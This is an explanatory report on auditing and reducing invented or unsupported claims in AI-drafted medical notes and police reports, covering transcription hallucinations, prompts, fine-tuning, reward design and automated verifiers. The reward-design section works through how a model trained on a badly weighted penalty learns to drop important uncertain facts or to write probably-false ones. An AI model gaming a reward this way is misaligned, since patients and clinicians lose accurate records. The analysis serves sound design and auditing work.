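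An auditor needs recordings to find errors software makes when it turns speech into text, because changing a word in a transcript can't reveal them. The recordings could be of actors reading the same script in different accents. Several actors should read the script in each accent, so that one actor's unclear speech isn't mistaken for an effect of the accent.

The best-known warning is *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which tested an early version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, on 13,140 short clips in spring 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text, and 38% of those inventions were potentially harmful. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that he had a "terror knife" and had killed a number of people.

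Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from speakers without it. This is likely because pauses and non-speech sounds took up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia, compared with 15% for the others, and Whisper tended to invent text more often when there was less speech. By December 2023, after an update, Whisper invented text in only 12 of the 187 clips where it had done so before, but nine of those 12 came from speakers with aphasia.

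Koenecke and colleagues found no such inventions when five rival services transcribed those 187 clips, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had picked the clips because Whisper failed on them, so the rivals could have invented text in other clips. In a follow-up study, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) again found inventions only in Whisper's transcripts, and 53 of the 56 cases came from speakers with aphasia. All six services they tested got more words wrong for speakers with aphasia, and error rates were also higher for African American speakers than for white speakers. The transcripts in the study date from October 2023.

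Later tests found the same problem in models other than Whisper. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on clips from company earnings calls. Each model invented text in between 21.4% and 43.8% of the clips. These rates are far higher than in normal use because the researchers chose clips on which the models disagreed. Many of the inventions were also harmless fillers such as "thank you". *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports low rates for two newer speech models on one set of recordings but up to 20% on noisier phone calls. An auditor should therefore include noisy calls and speech with long pauses.

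Patients who need an interpreter also risk having the interpreter's errors repeated by an AI scribe. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, staged five consultations in Spanish and English and recorded them for two AI scribes. The interpreting included 20 deliberate errors, ten in what patients said and ten in what doctors said. One scribe passed on eight of the patient errors but only three of the doctor errors, and the other passed on all ten of the patient errors but only two of the doctor errors.

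In one scene, a patient said their throat itched, the interpreter said it burned, and both notes recorded burning. An auditor who understood only English would mark this as supported, so at least one reviewer has to understand the patient's language. In another scene, the doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. Both notes still recorded that the patient had denied black stools.

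The experiment was small, and the researchers ran it in August 2025, so current products may do better. Still, *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a study of real consultations, also found a problem with language. The AI summaries were worse when patients switched between languages, though their quality didn't differ by patients' age, background or education.

### What a paired test can miss

A tool can pass a paired test and still produce more negative notes about Black patients. Suppose doctors have written "noncompliant" more often in Black patients' files, as in Chicago, and an AI tool summarises those files accurately. If the auditor changes the race in one file, "noncompliant" stays in both versions and the paired difference is zero. The tool has passed on the doctors' racial bias without adding any of its own.

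Real groups differ in many ways besides their names. Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026) found in *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* that patients with the disease had 2.46 times the odds of a negative description compared with Black patients without it. Their odds were similar to those of patients with opioid use disorder. The researchers suggest that the bias may have more to do with opioid use than with race. A test that changed only the patient's race would miss this difference, even though sickle cell disease in the US mostly affects Black people.

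*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites an audit of language models in emergency triage that had a similar result. Homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in patients' priority, but race, language and insurance did not. An auditor should therefore also run pairs that differ in housing, psychiatric history or substance use, and compare a sample of real drafts from each group with the recordings.

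Some groups can be harmed more than others even when error rates are equal. Suppose 2% of a tool's notes contain an unsupported attribution, for every group of patients. If the errors fall at random, someone with five notes has about a 10% chance of having at least one error on file, while someone with a chronic illness and 15 notes has a 26% chance. An invented drug habit is also more dangerous for a patient with sickle cell disease, who may need strong opioids in an emergency, than for someone with a rash. And patients who can't read the language of their notes are less likely to catch the error. The auditor should therefore report both the error rate per note and the number of people with a high-severity or critical unsupported claim on file for each group.

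## Instructing and training a model to stay within its source

An audit shows how often a tool writes unsupported claims, and about whom. Reducing their frequency can take an afternoon of rewriting the tool's instructions or a training project with thousands of labelled drafts. It makes sense to start with the measures that take the least work and repeat the audit after each one.

### A written rule for what a draft may say

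The language model in a drafting tool receives a prompt, a set of written instructions, along with each transcript. A prompt that only lists the headings of a medical note invites the model to fill every heading. A better one also limits what the model may say about the person:

> Use only the source material. Describe what the person did, and report what they said. Show who said something if only that person could know it or if accounts differ. Use "says" or "reports" for everyone, never "claims" or "insists". Do not assign a motive or a character trait. If someone gives a reason for their own conduct, record it as their statement. Give a diagnosis only if a named clinician states it in the source, and keep the clinician's degree of certainty. If the patient mentions a diagnosis, record it as the patient's report. If the source has no answer for a field, write "not documented". If the answer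 is inaudible, write "inaudible, ask again".

Without the rule, a tool might turn Daniel's account into this:

> Non-compliant patient with depression and insomnia. Lives with sister. No suicidal thoughts.

With the rule, the draft should look more like this:

> Missed appointments on the 3rd and 10th; says the bus was cancelled both times. Says he takes his tablets "most days". Says he is not sleeping. Says his sister thinks he is depressed; says he doesn't know whether he is. Diagnosis: not documented. Suicidal thoughts: not documented.

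The second draft is longer and less tidy, but the doctor can see that nobody asked about suicidal thoughts, which "No suicidal thoughts" would have hidden. The "not documented" entry gives the model something acceptable to write when it has no answer.

Other kinds of records need their own version of the instruction about diagnoses. For a police report, it could forbid any statement that a person committed an offence, and for a personnel file, it could forbid any judgment that a named manager hasn't made.

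Models can follow instructions of this kind fairly well. In Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci's experiment, models told to keep every "possible" almost always did, though the result doesn't show how much of their caution came from the instruction. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, asking a model to clean up a stigmatizing note afterwards worked poorly, so the rule should apply to the first draft.

### How Axon limits its police drafts

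*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* shows how a vendor built similar limits into a product. The paper doesn't name the product, but most of the paper's authors work for Axon and the system drafts reports from body-camera audio, so it is probably a version of Draft One.

The officer can enter the type of incident and the seriousness of the charge, but the system doesn't use either to write the draft. Axon wants the draft to reflect only the transcript and make no "conclusory statements about the suspect". This seems sensible, because a model that knew the charge was assault might describe an ambiguous shove as an attack. Leaving information out of the prompt is also more reliable than telling the model to ignore it.

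Where the transcript lacks something the report needs, the model writes an INSERT statement. This works like "not documented", except that the officer must edit every INSERT statement before the system lets them continue. The statements only mark gaps that the model has detected. If the model fills a gap with a plausible detail instead, no marker appears.

In the paper's blind comparison, reports written with the system scored almost the same on neutrality (4.13 versus 4.12) and objectivity (4.12 versus 4.11) as reports officers wrote unaided, so by those measures the limits did not make finished reports noticeably fairer. In the Australian test, Draft One invented a threat, which suggests that the limits don't always work.

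### Developers' rules for general-purpose models

Many drafting tools run on a general-purpose model whose developer has already trained it to follow rules. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are the best-known published examples. Under both, a model should be truthful and express uncertainty when it has reason to. Both also protect people's privacy. The Model Spec does this largely through limits on giving out private information, while the constitution makes privacy one of the interests the model weighs against others.

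These rules help, but they don't replace a drafting rule. Privacy rules mostly concern who may learn something about a person, so they may not keep an unsupported claim out of a note that the patient's doctor is entitled to read. Honesty rules concern whether the model has good reason to think a statement is true. "Probably depressed" could be an honest and even correct inference from Daniel's account and still fail the support test. Axon's ban on conclusory statements is much narrower than either company's general rules, but more useful for a record.

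### Collecting the passages first

When given a prompt, the model decides what the source contains and writes it up at the same time. The next measure splits this work into two steps. The model first copies out, word for word, the passages that matter for the record. It then writes the draft from those passages alone, without seeing the rest of the transcript, and links each sentence to its passage.

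For Daniel's medical note, part of the result might look like this:

| Passage copied from the source | Sentence in the draft |
|---|---|
| "I missed the clinic on the third and again on the tenth. They'd cancelled the bus both times." | Missed appointments on the 3rd and 10th; says the bus was cancelled both times. |
| "My sister reckons I'm depressed. I don't know, I'm just not sleeping." | Says his sister thinks he is depressed and that he doesn't know. Reports not sleeping. |
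| None | Diagnosis: not documented. |

A sentence with no passage beside it is easy to spot. Ordinary software can confirm that each passage appears in the transcript by matching the text. Checking whether the passage supports the sentence is harder and requires the methods in the next section.

Extraction can leave out information that the draft needs. If the model copies only "My sister reckons I'm depressed", Daniel's answer won't be available to the second step. The first step should therefore also copy the sentences on either side and the speaker's name. Anything it misses can't reach the draft, so if it leaves out the cancelled buses, the note will make Daniel look careless even though every sentence in it is supported.

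The model has to run a second time for every note, so the worker waits longer. For a short consultation, this may be a minor drawback.

### Fine-tuning on pairs of drafts

If a tool still writes too many unsupported claims, the developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Each example would contain source material and two drafts, identical except that one includes an unsupported claim. The supported draft might contain "missed two appointments; said the bus was cancelled" and the unsupported one "non-compliant with appointments".

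The simplest version trains the model to reproduce the supported drafts and uses the unsupported ones to train a detector or for the preference training described below. The two drafts should be about equally long, or the model may learn to prefer short drafts. The examples should also include many cases in which a clinician states a diagnosis and the supported draft records it. Otherwise the model could learn never to mention diagnoses.

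A health service may already have thousands of recordings matched with the notes that doctors eventually signed. These could be used for training instead of the pairs, but someone first needs to remove the doctors' own additions from the notes or mark them as such. The additions are legitimate, and include things like what a doctor saw during an examination. But a model trained to produce the signed note from the recording would learn to include findings that aren't in the recording, and it would have to make them up.

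Signed notes also contain stigmatizing language, which a model would learn to copy. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ways to find it. The researchers took 1,015 short passages from notes on women giving birth at Mount Sinai in New York, each centred on a word from a list of potentially biased terms. Clinicians labelled each passage as stigmatizing, neutral or "privileging" (describing the patient favourably). The researchers then compared models fine-tuned on 60% of the passages with models given only instructions, in some cases with examples.

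Fine-tuning consistently gave the best results. The top score came from GatorTron, a model trained on clinical text. It has 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 70 billion in the largest models tested. GatorTron's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of relevant passages it finds, was 0.96 out of 1. However, F1 fell below 0.70 on 275 passages from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries, which covered many specialties. A model trained on the Boston passages reached only 0.71 on the New York passages.

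The drop makes sense, since the same word can be a clinical description in one specialty and an insult in another. A hospital that wants to clean its training notes this way would have to label some of its own notes first. The New York test set had only about 200 passages. The general-purpose models were versions of Llama from 2024, so newer models might do much better from instructions alone. Landi and colleagues tested whether models can recognise biased language, but a model that recognises it could still write it.

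### Rewarding supported claims

In preference training, the model learns from its own drafts. It writes several for each source, and a reviewer or verifier (a program that compares claims with the source material) labels every claim. A formula turns the labels into a score (the reward), and training makes higher-scoring drafts more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. Scoring individual claims is better than giving the whole draft one mark, because a fluent note with a single invented allergy might still get a high mark.

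A simple reward subtracts points for unsupported claims and for omissions:

R = −(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) − λ × (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

The draft has m unsupported claims, and each s is the severity of one of them. It also leaves out n facts that it should have included, and each h is the harm that one of those omissions could do. λ sets how much omissions count compared with unsupported claims. A draft with no unsupported claims and no omissions scores zero.

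The severity levels from the earlier ranking need numbers, for example 1 for low, 3 for moderate, 10 for high and 30 for critical. Counting omissions also requires experts to list the facts that a good record of each training conversation would contain, as the clinicians did for Anderson and colleagues' test. Listing these facts is probably the most expensive part.

A developer might try to save that expense by penalizing only additions. Suppose Daniel tells his doctor, over background noise, that he sometimes drives home after a few drinks. In recordings this noisy, 80% of the sentences the model writes about such remarks are supported. If the sentence is wrong, Daniel could lose his licence and then his job, so its severity is high (10 points). If he did say it and the note leaves it out, nobody will talk to him about it and someone could die, so the omission is critical (30 points).

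The model has three options. It can write the sentence, leave it out, or write "Possible mention of drinking and driving, audio unclear, check recording". Suppose the reward charges 1 point for this flag because it takes up the doctor's time, and λ is 1. The average penalties are:

| What the model writes | Penalty on additions only | Penalty on additions and omissions |
|---|---|---|
| The plain sentence | 20% × 10 = 2 | 20% × 10 = 2 |
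| Nothing | 0 | 80% × 30 = 24 |
| The flag | 1 | 1 |

If training penalizes additions but not omissions, the model scores best by leaving the sentence out, even when the audio is clearer. A sentence with a 99% chance of being right would still lose 0.1 points on average, while omitting it would lose none. Over thousands of examples, the model would learn to drop anything it might get wrong, which in a busy clinic includes many of the things a doctor most needs to know.

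The omission penalty fixes this but creates a different danger if the flag isn't available. If p is the chance that the sentence is supported, writing it costs less than leaving it out whenever

p > s / (s + λh)

Here that means 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%. A model trained with only those two options would therefore learn to write that Daniel had driven drunk even when the claim was probably wrong. Kalai and colleagues found the same weakness in tests that give no credit for "I don't know". With the flag, the best choice is to write the sentence if p is above 90%, leave it out if p is below about 3%, and flag it in between. If the penalty for flagging were close to zero, the model would flag half the note and doctors would stop reading the flags.

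The reward is also only as accurate as the labels. If a verifier tends to accept motives because they sound reasonable, the model will learn to write reasonable-sounding motives. Developers should have people apply the support test to what the trained model writes from recordings it hasn't seen.

### Tools that earn money by finding diagnoses

All these measures depend on the tool's buyer wanting fewer unsupported claims, but in US health care an extra diagnosis can bring in money.

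The incentive is clearest in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run health plans for older and disabled Americans and the government pays them a yearly amount per person. The sicker a person's diagnosis codes make them look, the more the plan gets. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, in a plan that receives $12,000 for an average person. If the plan goes back through his records and adds a code for morbid obesity, the extra payment is

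$12,000 × (0.186 / 1.067) × (1 − 0.059) ≈ $1,970 a year

The 0.186 is the weight for morbid obesity, and the other two numbers are adjustments that apply to every plan. In this example the man meets the definition, but an unsupported code would bring in the same amount. KFF cites an official estimate that more intensive coding will increase payments to these plans by $28 billion in 2026.

The money goes to the plan first. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) write in *Policy brief* that doctors and hospitals benefit only if their contract with the plan shares it, although under other payment systems a fuller note can justify a higher bill directly. Dai and colleagues quote a vendor's claim that its scribe "drives revenue-cycle performance". They also report that documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit in a study of scribes at Texas Oncology, and that Riverside Health in Virginia recorded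 14% more of the diagnoses that raise Medicare Advantage payments.

This incentive could distort the reward formula. HCC Buddy, a trade site for people who code diagnoses, warns in *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent* (2026) that coders can never bill for a chronic condition missing from a note. The warning is fair, and an omission penalty would help. But if a developer set h by lost revenue instead of harm, the formula would push the model towards recording every profitable diagnosis, even those the conversation barely supported. A buyer should ask the vendor how it chose the weights and whether the drafting model is given billing information.

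In February 2026, the US health department's inspector general addressed part of this problem in its *Medicare Advantage Industry Segment-Specific Compliance Program Guidance*. The law firm Frier Levitt quotes the guidance's list of potentially abusive practices. One is prompting doctors, including through AI-generated prompts in the record system, to add diagnoses that raise payments and "that patients did not have or that did not affect" their care. Another is leaving a code in place after a review of the records shows it is unsupported.

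The first item is broader than the support test because it also covers a diagnosis that is true but irrelevant to the patient's treatment. The guidance is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, but Frier Levitt warns that ignoring it could help to show that a provider knowingly submitted false claims. The firm advises that every diagnosis code an AI tool suggests should be traceable to the patient's record and to the care given at that visit. HCC Buddy similarly tells coders that an AI prompt is only a lead and that the diagnosis must come from the clinician's own documentation.

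### Do fuller notes correct the record or inflate it?

Hospitals reply that many of the extra diagnoses are real and were missing from earlier notes. In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association, which represents hospital finance staff, argues that AI tools often pick up conditions already in the record that doctors had documented poorly. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the accusations against hospitals unsubstantiated. It attributes the rise in complex cases partly to an older, sicker population and points out that insurers have faced lawsuits over their own coding.

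Stack was responding to an analysis that linked AI-enabled coding to $2.3 billion in extra spending over three years. The analysis was done for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a group of insurers. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports a later estimate from the association of about $942 million over two years. Insurers have an interest in this conclusion, as hospitals do in the opposite one.

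A useful test case in the first analysis is anemia from blood loss after childbirth. In the 10% of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, the share of maternity admissions with this diagnosis rose from 4% to 12.3%. In the other hospitals, it rose from 7.9% to 8.2%. Blood transfusions hardly increased, which the insurers' analysts took as a sign that the patients were no sicker. Stack objects that doctors treat many cases with iron or observation, so the absence of a transfusion doesn't invalidate the diagnosis.

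He's right about transfusions. The fast-growing hospitals also started well below the others, which fits his explanation that they had been recording too few cases. But catching up would have taken them only to about 8%, and they went past 12%. Perhaps their patients differed, the other hospitals still miss many cases, or some of the new diagnoses are unsupported. We can't tell which from billing data, and the research isn't definitive about AI's role, according to DHInsights.

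A hospital could find out by sampling the additional diagnoses and checking whether a clinician had stated each one, in the recording or elsewhere in the record. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with signed notes. These audits are only possible if the audio still exists, and GAO, the US government's audit office, warns that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts. Dai and colleagues also want hospitals to turn off any setting that accepts suggested diagnoses automatically.

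## Checking each claim before the draft is filed

Even a model with careful instructions and good training will write some unsupported claims. A verifier can look for them before the signatory sees the draft.

### The steps of a check

The verifier follows much the same steps as a human reviewer. It first splits the draft into claims. Later steps can't flag a claim that this one leaves out, so the verifier should list every statement about the person, including the dull ones.

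Next, the verifier looks for passages in the source material that bear on each claim. For a short consultation, it can read the whole transcript. It has to search a long file, and should also look for passages that contradict the claim. A denial such as "no suicidal thoughts" needs a passage in which the patient denied them.

A language model then compares the claim with those passages and records the support label, the type of attribution and the severity, as a human auditor would.

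What happens next depends on the label and the severity. If the source says something weaker, the software rewrites the claim. If the source says nothing and the claim is trivial, the software deletes it. If the claim could do serious harm or the source is unclear, a person has to decide. Suppose Daniel's doctor also asked him about allergies, but his answer was inaudible:

| Claim in the draft | Closest passage | Label | Severity | Action |
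|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports not sleeping | "I'm just not sleeping." | Supported | None | Keep |
| Has depression | "My sister reckons I'm depressed. I don't know…" | Overstated | Moderate | Rewrite as "Says his sister thinks he is depressed; says he doesn't know." |
| Lives with his sister | None | Absent | Low | Delete |
| Allergic to aspirin | The doctor's question, then an inaudible answer | Absent | Critical | Escalate, so that someone asks Daniel again |

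The verifier should check each rewritten sentence too, because a rewrite can introduce a new error. If a sentence still fails after a set number of attempts, a person should take over.

### Optum's system

In October 2026, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues at Optum, a US health services company, published *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, which reports a test of a system that works roughly like this. The test used 250 synthetic encounters, each with a transcript and a reference note. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a version of Google's Gemma small enough to run on one consumer computer wrote new notes from the transcripts. A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did all the checking, so neither of the other two checked its own notes.

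A claim is supported only if the transcript states it or something clinically equivalent. For example, a high blood-pressure reading supports "elevated blood pressure". If the claim is a denial, the transcript must contain an explicit denial. A claim that is merely plausible is unsupported, so taking blood-pressure tablets doesn't support "hypertension" unless someone names or confirms the condition. "Not documented" always counts as supported because it only records a gap.

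The system accepts a note if it meets four conditions:

- **Factual score of at least 0.90:** the share of claims left after subtracting the unsupported ones that count as errors.
- **Completeness of at least 90%:** the share of key facts in the transcript that appear in the note.
- **Structure score of at least 0.60:** how well the findings, diagnoses and plan fit together and stay in their own sections.
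- **No critical unsupported claims.**

The verifier sorts unsupported claims into four categories. Two of them lower the factual score: inaccurate data, which includes invented findings, and claims that need review. The other two cover things that nobody discussed but may be true, and reasonable "clinical reasoning", which includes an inferred diagnosis. Claims in these two categories lower the score only if the verifier rates them critical. Fatehi and colleagues made this exception because most notes that narrowly failed an earlier version of the score contained no claims in the two more serious categories.

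The exception makes sense for routine phrasing, but it leaves a serious gap for attributions. "Has depression" would fail the definition of support, but the system could still class it as clinical reasoning and accept the note. The 0.90 threshold is also lenient. A note with 40 claims could pass with four invented ones if none was critical. For records about people, it would be safer to reject any draft with an unsupported diagnosis, motive or trait, whatever its overall score.

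When a note fails, the model receives a list of the problems and writes a revision. The software then uses the revision to replace only the flagged sections. The researchers first told the model to leave the good sections alone, but the small model would fix one section and damage another, for example by copying the plan into the assessment. The model is also told to remove any claim it can't correct without inventing something.

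The system accepted 74.8% of GPT-4.1's first drafts and 26.8% of Gemma's. With up to three drafts per encounter, acceptance rose to 98.4% for GPT-4.1 and 75.2% for Gemma. When GPT-4.1 took over the 62 encounters in which Gemma had failed, the two models together produced an acceptable note for 249 of the 250 encounters.

Two of GPT-4.1's four failures occurred because the provider's content filter blocked transcripts about trauma and self-harm, so the model wrote no note. A service that handles such conversations would need a fallback. With GPT-4.1 as the writer, a typical note took about a minute and cost 12 cents, 11 of which went to checking.

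### Why acceptance is not proof of accuracy

The verifier accepted only 32.4% of the dataset's own reference notes. Most of the rejected notes left out too many key facts. Reference notes contained 82.5% of the key facts on average and needed 90% to pass. The verifier also flagged ten critical unsupported claims in nine of the notes, including one about a drug that is not in the transcript.

The reference notes that come with a dataset are only examples, and they can be wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, ran an automated audit of 98 reference notes from two public collections and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. In one case, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. So some of Optum's ten flags are probably real errors, but others may be the verifier's mistakes, and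 no clinician reviewed the flags to find out.

The bigger problem is that the same verifier flags what the model should fix and then grades the result. By definition, an accepted note is one in which the verifier detected no critical unsupported claims. As in training, any errors it tends to miss will survive, and a 99.6% acceptance rate wouldn't reveal them.

Other results from the study show that a score can improve without outside confirmation. Among 183 notes that Gemma revised, the completeness score rose in 176, while the wording moved further from the reference note in 165. The notes did not necessarily get worse, because the reference notes leave out a lot. More encouragingly, the Gemma notes that the system accepted were closer to their references than those it rejected, even though the verifier never saw the references.

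Fatehi and colleagues acknowledge that acceptance shows that a note conforms to their verifier, not that it is clinically correct. To test correctness, people would have to compare a sample of accepted notes with real recordings, without seeing the verifier's labels. Any clinic that buys such a system could do this with the audit method described earlier.

### A real quotation can support the wrong claim

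When a model attaches a word-for-word quotation to every claim, it is tempting to check only that the quotations are real.

Checking that a quotation is genuine isn't enough, because it may not fully support the claim it is attached to. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), a study from Johns Hopkins University, tested 14 models on 222 invented questions about heart disease and diabetes care. Each model received relevant sections of published clinical guidelines and had to back every claim in its answer with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

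In most of the failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a woman should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported the advice about aspirin but didn't mention 12 weeks. Zhang and colleagues call this an unsupported addition, and it was by far the most common failure. They also found claims that made a recommendation stronger, applied it to more people, or presented an association as a cause.

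All four can happen in a personal record, even with an accurate quotation from Daniel beside the claim:

| Real quotation | Claim it doesn't support | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I missed the clinic on the third and again on the tenth." | Missed two appointments and didn't call. | Adds a detail |
| "My sister reckons I'm depressed." | Is depressed. | Makes an opinion a fact |
| "On Friday I left work at two without telling anyone." | Leaves work without telling anyone. | Turns one day into a habit |
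| "I don't know, I'm just not sleeping." | Can't sleep because of depression. | Adds a cause |

Often the missing evidence was in the source, but the model had quoted too little of it. Zhang and colleagues used another model to search the same guideline sections for the missing parts, which raised the share of supported claims for Claude Opus 5 from 37.1% to 85.1%. The second figure may be a little high, because the software confirmed that the new quotations were genuine but didn't recheck whether they supported the claims. Telling Claude Opus 5 to quote support for every point raised the share to only 54.0%. Short sentences also help. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59% of cited claims with fewer than 25 words, but only 28% of those with 35 or more.

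The percentages apply to questions about guidelines, so they don't predict how a scribe would perform on a transcript. But *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026), a study of real patient notes, found the same weakness. It describes a system that looks for six bowel-related symptoms and a family history of colorectal cancer. The system first checks that the quoted evidence is in the note and then, separately, that it supports the finding. In one case, the model recorded abdominal pain but cited a sentence from the note about rectal bleeding as evidence.

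Of the 367 findings that the system sent for correction, 222 had a problem with meaning or context and only eight rested on a quotation that wasn't in the note, so checking only whether quotations exist would have missed most of the errors. The full check raised the share of reported findings that were correct from 76.4% to 84.9%, and sent 1.5% of all findings to a person after up to five rounds of correction. Correction fixed 98 wrong labels but made 35 correct ones wrong, which is a good reason not to let software rewrite severe claims by itself. The model was small and dates from 2024, so a newer one might introduce fewer errors.

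### How many flags to expect

Suppose a tool writes 10,000 claims and 100 of them are unsupported. The verifier catches 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones:

- Correct flags: 90% × 100 = 90
- False flags: 2% × 9,900 = 198
- Total flags: 288
- Unsupported claims missed: 10

This verifier classifies nearly 98% of all claims correctly, but only 31% of the claims it flags are unsupported. There are so many sound claims that even a small error rate produces more false flags than there are unsupported claims. If the software deleted everything it flagged, it would remove 198 sound statements, possibly including some about allergies, along with 90 unsupported ones.

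At 40 claims per note, the 10,000 claims fill 250 notes, so a worker would see slightly more than one flag per note. That is manageable, but people may stop taking flags seriously if two out of three are wrong. Catching 99% of the unsupported claims would barely help, because only a third of the flags would then be right. Cutting the false-flag rate from 2% to 0.5% would make almost two-thirds of the flags right.

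The ten missed claims could still include a false accusation, so it makes sense to set the verifier to flag attributions more readily than other claims. If 500 of the 10,000 claims are attributions, a 10% false-flag rate for them would add at most 50 false flags.

Both error rates depend heavily on the verifier's instructions. In their test of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues had the same model check 1,295 suspected errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% when told to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to, and 79.0% when told to confirm anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of the same notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

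A vendor can report a lower hallucination rate by choosing a more lenient verifier. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a study by the medical AI company Augnito, compared two verifiers on notes from 100 consultations. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% with a verifier that accepted only what the transcript stated. It was 9.1% with one that also accepted reasonable medical inferences and could look up medical terms, close to the 10.4% that human reviewers found.

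Much of this change is sensible. The first verifier had rejected "lisinopril" because the patient used the brand name Zestril, and "postprandial" because the patient said "after I eat". But the second also accepted "peptic ulcer disease" as a diagnosis when the doctor had never named it. The study's sample note shows how easily an inference can be mistaken for a translation into medical terms. It records a "15 pack-year" smoking history, equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years, but the patient had said only that he smoked for about 15 years.

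Augnito argues that a verifier that rejects valid inferences will push developers towards less useful notes. That's a fair concern, and a tool could address it by offering the inference to the doctor as a suggestion outside the draft. The diagnosis would then enter the record only if the doctor made it. A buyer comparing two error rates should ask for the verifier's instructions along with the numbers.

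### The attributions that are hardest to catch

Errors of certainty, in which a note presents a plan as done or a possibility as definite, are harder to confirm than wrong numbers. The strict panel of models that Fox and colleagues used confirmed only 4.5% of suspected errors of certainty, compared with 32.2% of suspected dose or measurement errors. Some of the suspicions were surely wrong. However, two clinicians reviewed 13 suspected errors of various kinds that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be real. The clinicians also confirmed nearly everything else they saw, so they may have been too willing to agree. Still, a verifier that confirms only indisputable errors will probably miss many overstatements.

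A single word can imply a motive. If a police draft says that Daniel "fled", the verifier may extract only the claim that he left, find that he did, and label it supported. "Refused", "admitted" and "insisted" cause the same problem. One remedy is to have the verifier replace each loaded word with a plain one and list the meaning that is lost. Changing "fled" to "left" removes the suggestion that he was escaping from something, which the verifier can then check as a separate claim.

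Professional terms can also imply more than anyone said. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician asked a patient about hearing voices, and the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician thought this was a very good translation, but a later reader could take it to mean that the clinician had formally assessed the symptom. A verifier that compares only the basic meaning would not flag it.

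True facts can mislead through selection and order. Take this version of Daniel's Friday:

> Daniel left work at two without telling anyone. Two men were fighting by the gate. A police officer stopped Daniel.

His account supports each of the three sentences, but together they suggest that he was involved in the fight, because the draft leaves out that he went the other way. A verifier that checks one claim at a time will pass this draft.

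The harm here comes from a missing fact, and models are bad at detecting those. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for automated judges on pairs of notes that differed by one error, checking whether each design gave the flawed note a lower score. The designs did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would get 50%.

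The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the better of two such methods still detected only 36.9% of notes with an omission, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. For a police report or personnel file, the list should at least include every explanation the person gave for their own conduct. The verifier could also write down what a reader would probably conclude from the whole draft and test that as a claim, though nobody seems to have measured how well this works for insinuation.

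A verifier that reads only the transcript can't catch transcription errors, such as "I do drink" for "I don't drink". Passages where a second speech recognition program produces a different transcript can point to possible errors, but both programs may get the same mumbled words wrong. For critical and high-severity claims, someone should listen to the recording.

### What a word list adds

Software can also run the separate check for stigmatizing language, most simply with a list of words. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) describes a list of 251 words and phrases drawn from earlier published lists. The software finds each term regardless of capital letters or word endings, then applies rules about its context. This method is fast and takes little computing power, and the worker can see which word caused the flag.

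Many word-list matches are harmless. In *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025) studied 5,043 sentences from hospital discharge summaries, each containing a word or phrase that can be stigmatizing. Human reviewers had judged 35.6% of the sentences not to be stigmatizing, but a word list alone would have flagged them all.

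The word may not even describe the patient. In the passages that Landi and colleagues used, "unwilling" was neutral when a relative was unwilling to reveal a patient's psychiatric history, but stigmatizing when a woman in pain was "unwilling" to continue having her labour induced. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (2025) also compared published lists and found common themes, but differences in which language they treat as stigmatizing.

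A language model can judge the context of each match. Chen and colleagues gave models the sentences with instructions but no examples, and the best model had an F1 score of 0.858. With 32 labelled examples, the best score was 0.901, and a smaller model trained on 3,543 labelled sentences reached 0.931. These scores are less impressive than they look, because labelling every sentence as stigmatizing would score about 0.78. The researchers could use only models that ran on their own computers, so current commercial models may do better.

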